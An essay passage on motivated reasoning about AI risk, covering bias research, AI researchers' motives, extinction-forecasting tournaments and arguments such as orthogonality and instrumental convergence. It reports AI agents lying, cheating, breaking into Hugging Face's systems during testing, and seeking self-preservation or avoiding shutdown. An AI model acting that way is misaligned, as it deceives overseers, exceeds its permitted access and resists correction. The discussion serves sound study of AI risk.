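In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself. The blind spot was somewhat larger in people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and reflective thinking. People who considered themselves less biased than others were generally no better at avoiding the biases in question. West and colleagues noted that most biases psychologists have studied are weaker in people with higher cognitive ability, so the finding doesn't mean that intelligent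 people are more biased overall.

*Developing the Bias Blind Spot* found the blind spot in children as young as seven. Its explanation, which is probably right, is that people look inward for signs of bias and find none because bias often works unconsciously. The LessWrong user Hazard made a similar mistake about being upset. Scientific experience doesn't seem to cure the blind spot. The scientists surveyed in *Biases in ecological research* thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones.

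Motivated reasoning about AI is closest to what psychologists call myside bias, the tendency to produce and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks. Stanovich (2013) reported that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. Open-mindedness, as measured by questionnaires, doesn't clearly help either. People who score higher on it do better on most tests of rational thinking, but *Metareasoning*, a 2025 review, calls it "disconcerting" that studies consistently find no less myside bias among them.

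An experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, suggested that skill with numbers could even make things worse. They recruited 1,111 American adults and showed some of them the made-up results of a test of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

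Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime fell or rose, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so the correct answer favoured the cream or the ban for only one half.

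Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun ban problem, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points among the highly numerate and about 25 among the less numerate. A double standard would explain this. People would accept the obvious answer if it suited their politics and look again if it didn't, and numerate people would be more likely to find the calculation that overturns it.

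Larger studies have not confirmed that numeracy widens the gap. Persson and colleagues did not find this effect in a 2021 replication, and in 2023 Stagnaro and colleagues found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. Numeracy therefore probably doesn't make people more partisan, but it doesn't seem to protect them from motivated reasoning either. These experiments were about politics, and nobody has shown that AI researchers behave the same way when they judge the risk from their own work.

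### Motives for calm and motives for alarm

In his 2023 essay, Bengio described one reason people stay calm about AI risk: they want to think of themselves as good, and it is easier to take comfort in reassuring arguments than to face the possibility that their work is harmful. Many also have careers and money at stake. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares could lose a great deal if their company slowed down. Even if an employee never thinks about her shares when she judges a safety test, they may still influence her, because people don't detect their own biases by looking inward.

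People can have motives for being alarmed about AI too. Someone who has warned about it for years has a reputation to protect, and often has friends and admirers who agree. Trying to save humanity can give a person's life more meaning than most jobs do.

Bengio now has motives of this kind himself, because fewer people would fund his non-profit, LawZero, if they thought AI was harmless. LawZero aims to build safe AI away from commercial pressure. It had raised $30 million from donors when he launched it in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2026, he wrote, the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work.

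Bengio had anticipated the problem in 2023, when he encouraged people with strong positions on either side, "including myself of course!", to explore the emotions behind their certainty. He thought that expressing certainty of doom and ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction were both incompatible with an open mind.

A sense of mission can also make people alarmed about one thing and calm about another. Zarkesh (2026), who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, described this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* after leaving the company. Employees who think their company is more responsible than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, even if this means compromising on safety. But that reason depends on taking a dim view of the rivals. Zarkesh wrote that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions,"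 so employees also have a motive to stay cynical.

Such a person can fear AI and distrust other companies while feeling comfortable about her own work, so asking whether her feelings push her towards alarm or calm is too simple. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying the training of its next model, but recognised the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. Former employees have motives too, since people don't like to think they gave up a good job for nothing.

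### When a motive counts against a belief

Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that it is false. A child may believe that the Earth goes round the Sun only because she wants to please her teacher, and she is still right. Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Saying that Bengio is a worried grandfather doesn't challenge any of the premises of Russell's argument.

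A person's motives matter more when others have to rely on their word. Most people can't check technical claims about AI, and they can't judge the experts by a long record of forecasts about catastrophe, because there isn't one. So they have to treat an expert's opinion as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether the expert would have said the same thing if it weren't true.

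Suppose a listener starts by thinking that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert then warns that the danger is serious. Bayes' rule gives the listener's new estimate for three imaginary experts:

| Expert | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly open-minded | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
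| Would warn regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Reluctant to warn | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% |

The warning from the expert who would warn regardless is not evidence of either danger or safety, so the listener's estimate stays at 10%. Most biased people are less extreme. If fear makes an expert somewhat too ready to warn, the warning still carries some information. A warning from someone with strong motives to keep quiet can be stronger evidence than one from an open-minded person, because people with those motives seldom give false alarms.

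In early 2023, Bengio was close to being a reluctant expert. His career and self-image gave him reasons to stay calm about AI, but he changed his mind within months of seeing new evidence in the field he knew best. This is fairly good evidence that something important had happened in AI, but weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because he knows much more about neural networks than about how governments and companies will respond to them.

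Outsiders learn less from his later warnings, since they would now expect him to give them. They can still ask whether he can become less worried as well as more worried. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he had become more optimistic because he saw a technical solution. He wanted to build an AI with no agenda of its own that would only make honest predictions and could then help oversee more powerful systems. So he can still accept good news, though here the good news is his own project. It would be more impressive if he became less worried because of someone else's research, or lost confidence in his own.

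### Bengio's later warnings

Bengio's public statements have become more urgent since 2025. In October 2025 he warned that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could bring humanity closer to extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Early in 2026 he said in an interview that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", referring to early signs of deception and cheating in leading models (Transformer, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio*).

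More serious incidents followed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* offered hypotheses about the cause of such behaviour. Companies first train a model to imitate text by people, who pursue goals, and then reward it for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. The resulting model behaves as though it were seeking rewards, and staying in operation or gaining control helps with almost any goal. Bengio expects the behaviour to worsen as AI becomes more capable, unless developers change how they train it.

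These incidents are much better evidence that AI agents will act against their instructions than anything Bengio had in 2019. They don't show how likely such agents are to kill everyone, and people's fears or hopes can still influence how far they extrapolate from the incidents.

In his open letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio called on researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to more information and resources than the public has. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and he rejected each company's claim that it had to win because only it would use AI morally. He also wrote that LawZero and organisations like it lacked "time, and people like you". Because he was recruiting as well as warning, his case for leaving should be examined closely, but not dismissed for that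 reason.

### Staff who left and staff who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his statement, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they must build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

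Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't demand restraint while it can't see what the companies are doing.

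Two employees who stayed largely agreed with Coxon about the danger. As Nolan reported, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

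If money were the main influence on these estimates, one would expect the opposite, since senior people usually have the most to lose. Benton adds that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before there was money in language models. Coxon reports that executives and senior researchers express their fears in private but tone them down in public, which counts against the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon and Benton are only two witnesses, both critical of the industry, but they had heard the private conversations.

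Coxon and Hubinger therefore seem to disagree more about what to do than about how dangerous AI is. In his 2023 essay, Bengio describes a similar disagreement between Szilard and Fermi over the nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who put the chance of one at 10%, thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

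People who stay usually argue that if they left, someone less careful would replace them. Benton says many of his former colleagues feel trapped by this argument. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon told *Time* that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Some who stay still speak out, as Hubinger and Marks did. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

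Employees who believe they do more good by staying may well be right, but the belief is hard to test, and acting on it lets them keep their salary. It is just as hard to test the belief that one does more good by leaving, which brings relief to someone who feels guilty. Either group could make its belief easier to check by saying in advance what would change it, as the hunger striker Elliot Callender did when he listed the conditions for ending his fast. An employee could write down which accident, broken promise or failed safety test would make her resign. If she can't think of any, her belief that staying helps probably doesn't depend on what the company does.

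## Forecasting tournaments on human extinction

Entrants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities for future events, and the organisers later score them against what happened. If anyone can keep feelings from distorting a judgement of fact, it should be the people who score best. In 2022 researchers recruited 80 such forecasters, along with 89 specialists in various dangers, and asked them how likely humanity is to die out by 2100.

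### How to score a forecast

The standard measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

A low average score requires calibration, which Galef found so lacking in Spock, but calibration isn't enough. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but that wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. She also needs what *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls resolution, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

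The psychologist Philip Tetlock used Brier scores to identify "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% or so of the thousands of volunteers in a tournament that an American intelligence agency began funding in 2011. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146, compared with 0.195 for regular forecasters (lower is better). It adds that tournament questions are unusually clear-cut, unlike most of what people need to predict. Superforecasters also earned the title on questions whose answers were known within about two years.

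### Why one catastrophe can't settle the argument

Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of some disaster and another gives 10%. Their Brier scores depend on what happens:

| Forecast | Disaster doesn't happen | Disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 1% gets the better score. But she would also get it nine times out of ten if the true chance were 10%, so her score is very weak evidence that her forecast was more accurate.

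More questions would help distinguish the two forecasters. If there were 100 separate dangers of this kind and ten of them struck, the 10% forecaster would average 0.09 and the 1% forecaster 0.0981, but the gap is small enough that chance could obscure it. It would take nearly 180 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance.

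Human extinction is a single question, so forecasters can't build a track record on it. By Bayes' rule, survival to 2100 would favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance over one who gave it 10% by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1, which would barely change anyone's mind. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such questions is slow and that it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant one.

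### Four months of argument in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for another round of debate and revision. In the fourth stage, all participants could change their forecasts one last time.

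Because the organisers could not pay people for being right about 2100, they rewarded them for predicting other participants' answers to the long-range questions, and gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. The table shows the median answers about this century. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
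|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The specialists in the first two rows work on AI. They thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of debate did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others.

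According to the same announcement, the people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. This supports the low estimates less than it seems to, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone whose opinion is near the typical one will therefore usually guess the typical opinion well, whether or not that opinion is right.

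Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that nobody changed their mind because participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views rather than weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Participants may have done this more freely because decades would pass before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. In support, Karger and colleagues point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

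That pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable than it was in 2022. The sceptics didn't change their minds either, so any explanation of the stalemate has to apply to both sides.

Tedium may explain some of this. Participants who commented on the announcement complained that replies in comment threads could take more than a week, and about having a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Of the specialists, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

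About 42% of the specialists had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and takes extinction seriously. People rarely make a career of studying a danger they think is imaginary, so a panel of specialists will tend towards alarm even if each of them reasons well.

In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in one version of the questionnaire and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. These changes can't have altered people's dread 750,000-fold, so many of them probably had no settled estimate for their feelings to distort. A member of the institute's staff expected the wording to matter less to tournament participants. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could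 still account for an eightfold gap.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. It called this an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out where they disagree. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" here includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

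Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their opinions most. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group's opinions changed much during the project, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented it as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

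The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics' estimate suggests that they took the risk seriously. Most of them seem to have thought that the danger was further away, or that people would have time to deal with it.

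Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reported that the groups also disagreed about who has the burden of proof. Someone who starts from humanity's long record of survival will want strong evidence before predicting its end this century, while someone who starts from the thought that no species has ever controlled a more intelligent one will want strong evidence that people can. Both are choosing prior odds, and neither is making a mistake that the other could point to. An anxious or easy-going temperament could influence that choice without producing a bad argument, so a debate might never reveal the influence.

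Superforecasters and specialists also disagreed less about what to do than one would expect from their forecasts. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of preventing such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Who underestimated AI

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's questions. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

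| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

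Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions, so the results do not show that specialists understood technology better. Specialists also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and there they were further from the truth. The median specialist expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

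The superforecasters' mistake about AI looks more like a misapplied good habit than wishful thinking. Most things change slowly, so forecasters who expect little change usually do well. Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat a simple formula that predicted no change at all. But AI changed quickly, and people who had learned to distrust exciting predictions were slow to see it.

Specialists and superforecasters have since changed their minds a good deal. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys both groups regularly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would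 agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median specialist expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Together, the superforecasters' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. At the end of the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster had given a 13% chance by 2070. The comparison is rough because the definitions and the people differ. A better comparison comes from a question the panel answered twice, nine months apart, about how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and specialists' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap between the two groups.

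The superforecasters apparently changed their views after four years of AI progress, though four months of argument had hardly moved them. This is some evidence for the belief reading, since people protecting a comfortable opinion could have found reasons to dismiss the new systems. The change should also affect their estimates of extinction, because in 2022 they thought extinction by AI was more than four times as likely if AGI or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070.

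Specialists' estimates of risk also depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median specialist gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period this century if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

### What improves a forecast

The best evidence on training comes from Tetlock's earlier tournament, which randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of instruction improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years. The lessons included starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is a modest gain but a very good one for an hour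 of training.

Working in teams helped more. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that after the first year, volunteers in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone. Teammates can point out a bias that a forecaster can't detect through introspection, though they can also talk each other into the same mistake.

Combining forecasts is the simplest method, and it works even if the forecasters never meet. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts, roughly enough to lift an average participant above 84% of the others. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so if one person is too frightened and another too cheerful, the median may be about right. But the median can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and both groups underestimated AI.

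### Whether sad people are wiser

Mood can distort estimates of risk. In a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who read a short newspaper report of a tragic death gave higher estimates of deaths from many causes, including ones unrelated to the story. A happy story lowered the estimates.

In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, much as fearful flyers gave higher estimates for lightning setting fire to their house. General gloom would explain this, but so would a considered opinion that governments are bad at handling new dangers, which would be a good reason to raise all the estimates.

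Hope also distorts forecasts, and payment and feedback don't always correct this. For *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor had American football fans predict games every week of the 2008 season. The fans had a financial incentive to be accurate and saw the results each week, but they were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. Superforecasters might do better, since these were ordinary fans rather than selected forecasters. But people forecasting extinction get no weekly results, and they presumably care more about the outcome than fans care about football.

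If hope makes people too optimistic, sad people might be more accurate. This idea, called depressive realism, comes from a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. Students chose whether to press a button, watched whether a green light came on, and estimated how much control they had over the light. In some versions they had none. Students with symptoms of depression tended to realise this, while the others often thought they had some control, especially when the light came on frequently.

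The result became famous but has not held up well. Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the task with 246 online workers and 134 students, and added a test of overconfidence. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), they reported no link between symptoms of depression and accuracy on either measure. Neither study asked anyone to forecast world events, but there is still little reason to trust an estimate of doom more because the forecaster is unhappy, or to recommend unhappiness as a remedy for wishful thinking.

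### Forecasters without bodies

Language models can't be hungry or tired, and they have no children to worry about. If bodily drives and emotions seriously harmed people's forecasting, one might expect models with enough knowledge and skill to beat people easily.

AI forecasters have caught up quickly. The forecasting website Metaculus compares its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, which are programs that use language models to gather news and estimate probabilities. The questions are short-range, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave the correct answer a probability of about 49% and the professionals gave it 60%.

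The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, which is far too close to zero to distinguish from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

Results from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), superforecasters hadn't expected AI to beat them on this test until 2028, though many doubted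 that such a result would mean much.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their staying ahead, but its *Not So Fast* makes some good points. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the comparison statistically. The systems may also copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price they received, so this finding doesn't favour people over machines.

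The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts because people and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. Its results also suggest that the two forecast almost equally well. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now thinks AI agents are close to human performance, though he had not thought so a year earlier.

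These results count against a strong version of Damasio's view, on which good judgement under uncertainty needs signals from the body, because bots without bodies forecast about as well as professionals. The results don't show that the professionals' feelings do no harm, since bots differ from people in many other ways. Bots can read far more news in an hour, and they learned from text written by people, which contains plenty of human hope and fear. The near-tie does suggest that feelings don't reduce the best forecasters' accuracy very much on questions like these. However, these are also the questions on which feelings are least likely to interfere, because few people worry about things like Tesla's deliveries.

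### From two years to eighty

Participants' short-run forecasting accuracy did not help in choosing between a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction by AI. In its 2025 check, the institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

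This test could have missed a real connection, because with only 38 questions it is hard to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. The accuracy records of superforecasters and specialists also give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction, since the most and least accurate types of participant were only 0.18 standard deviations apart on average.

Skill at short-range forecasting shows that the belief reading is true of some people in some conditions. Superforecasters make well-calibrated judgements about wars, elections and prices, even though they presumably have hopes and fears about them. But they could look up how often similar things had happened, and they learned from regular scores when they were too confident. A forecaster thinking about extinction has neither aid, so short-range results are limited evidence of how well anyone can judge that risk.

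Some habits that make people good at short-range questions may mislead them about human extinction. Expecting little change works well over two years but less well over eighty, and for AI it worked badly even over three. People with the opposite habit, who follow an argument wherever it leads, still rely on whatever made its premises seem plausible.

More of the tournament's results will arrive in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote about the risks of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, both groups will score badly, the superforecasters slightly worse. That will teach people something about who can foresee AI's capabilities, but they will still have to judge for themselves how AI will affect them.

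## Contraception, intelligence and goals in the argument that AI is dangerous

The argument that AI could kill everyone rests on its own assumptions about reason and drives, because it depends on predicting what a very capable machine would try to do. In the usual version, a machine could reason far better than people and still pursue a goal that people find pointless or monstrous. This seems to conflict with the override claim, because if good reasoning can free people from the drives evolution gave them, perhaps it could also free a machine from the goals its makers gave it.

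### Sex without children

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare AI training to evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured traits that helped genes spread. It produced people who enjoy sex and sweet food, and those people invented contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar could happen with AI. A company rewards a model for its behaviour in training, but the model may end up with aims that only happened to coincide with the reward during training. Once it is more capable and has new options, it may pursue those aims in ways nobody intended.

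The analogy also shows why it wouldn't be enough for an AI to understand what its makers want. Biologists know what natural selection favoured, but few male biologists donate sperm as often as clinics allow. An AI could likewise know exactly what its makers intended and not care.

A couple who use a condom satisfy their sexual desire while preventing it from serving its evolved function, which is to produce children. This can look like reason overriding biology, but the couple haven't overridden their desire. For most of human history, people who wanted sex tended to have children whether or not they cared about spreading their genes. Contraception lets modern couples have sex without having children, and they don't have to resist any urge to do so.

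Some uses of contraception do take self-control. A woman who longs for a baby but keeps taking the pill until she finishes medical school is holding back a strong desire for the sake of a plan. That supports the control reading, though less strongly than a hunger strike does. But a person can also defeat a drive's function without reasoning, as when someone defeats the function of his appetite by eating sweets until he ruins his health.

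The analogy works better for Yudkowsky and Soares's purpose, as an example of a process that selects for one thing and produces minds that want another. But it is only one example, and the mismatch is partial, since most people still want children and love the ones they have.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in essays on LessWrong in 2022 and 2023 that evolution is also a poor model of AI training. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain with some built-in rewards and ways of learning. Each person then learns what to value from experience, and natural selection can't correct that learning as it happens. AI training repeatedly adjusts the network directly, in response to what the network has just done. Pope thinks a person's learning over a lifetime is a better comparison.

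Correction can also be faster in AI. Modern contraceptives are far too recent for natural selection to have had much effect on how people respond to them, but a company that caught a model doing something comparable could change the training within weeks.

These points weaken the analogy considerably, but they don't show that training gives an AI the aims its makers intend. A company can correct only the behaviour it notices, and years of praise and punishment don't reliably give children the values their parents hoped for. People can also argue that AI is dangerous without mentioning evolution. Bengio, for example, explains why AI agents lie and cheat by pointing to how companies train them.

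Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". Similarly, pilots may fly for the money, the uniform or the view, and still land the plane every time. The claim that alien motivations would lead to disaster therefore needs a further argument.

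### Stanovich's robots

Keith Stanovich, the psychologist who studied myside bias, gives more importance to people's ability to defy their genes. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines that genes build to get themselves copied, and had cited contraception as proof that people can rebel against them. Stanovich developed this idea into an account of rationality in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004).

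Genes can't respond to events as fast as a brain can, so natural selection gave people general goals and the flexibility to work out how to achieve them. As a result, what is good for a person can differ from what spreads her genes. When the two conflict, Stanovich thinks a rational person should put her own interests first. This takes reasoning, because many quick, automatic responses evolved to spread genes even when that harms the person, and she may have to notice and suppress them.

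However, people can act against the spread of their genes without overriding a drive. A couple on the pill does this while satisfying their sex drive. A married man who turns down an affair that might have produced a child does it by resisting that drive, so only his case supports the control reading.

Stanovich also argues that people can evaluate their desires as well as pursue them. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't. This comes closer to what a machine would have to do to correct its own goals. But the smoker judges his craving by other things he cares about, such as living to see his grandchildren, so Hume could accept the example. A machine could do the same only if it had something to judge its goals by.

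### Any intelligence with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of possible goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a very intelligent machine whose goal is to be stupid.

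Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at working out how to achieve goals. That skill can serve any goal, just as a route planner can find the fastest way to a hospital or to a casino. The thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that real AI systems will probably have bizarre goals. It matters because it contradicts the popular reassurance that a sufficiently intelligent machine would inevitably be good.

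The thesis is easy to believe if Hume was right that reasoning alone never moves anyone. A machine could then learn every fact about suffering without acquiring any wish to prevent it. But Bostrom says that he doesn't need Hume. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that killing is wrong, can motivate an agent by themselves. He describes three ways in which the thesis could still be true:

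- The machine has some other desire that is strong enough to outweigh the belief.
- The machine becomes extremely intelligent without ever forming beliefs of that kind.
- The machine works so differently from a human mind that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

The outweighing desire is the most convincing of these because people experience it all the time, as when terror keeps a passenger from flying to Lisbon to testify. It is harder to believe that a machine could outwit everyone without forming moral beliefs, since it would need to understand people very well. But it could understand their moral opinions without sharing them, as an atheist historian can understand the Reformation.

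Bostrom combined this with a claim called instrumental convergence. Whatever a machine's final goal is, the machine is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". On this view, a machine could act as though it had a drive to survive even though nobody gave it one.

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) objects that this idea is too unclear to have produced real predictions about the world, and that on the clearest interpretation its predictions of AI behaviour have been poor. Arepo had earlier argued that the orthogonality thesis didn't support the case for doom either. That is too strong, because the thesis counters the view that intelligence guarantees kindness. But it does little more, since knowing that a paperclip maximiser is possible tells us very little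 about what OpenAI or Google will build.

### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

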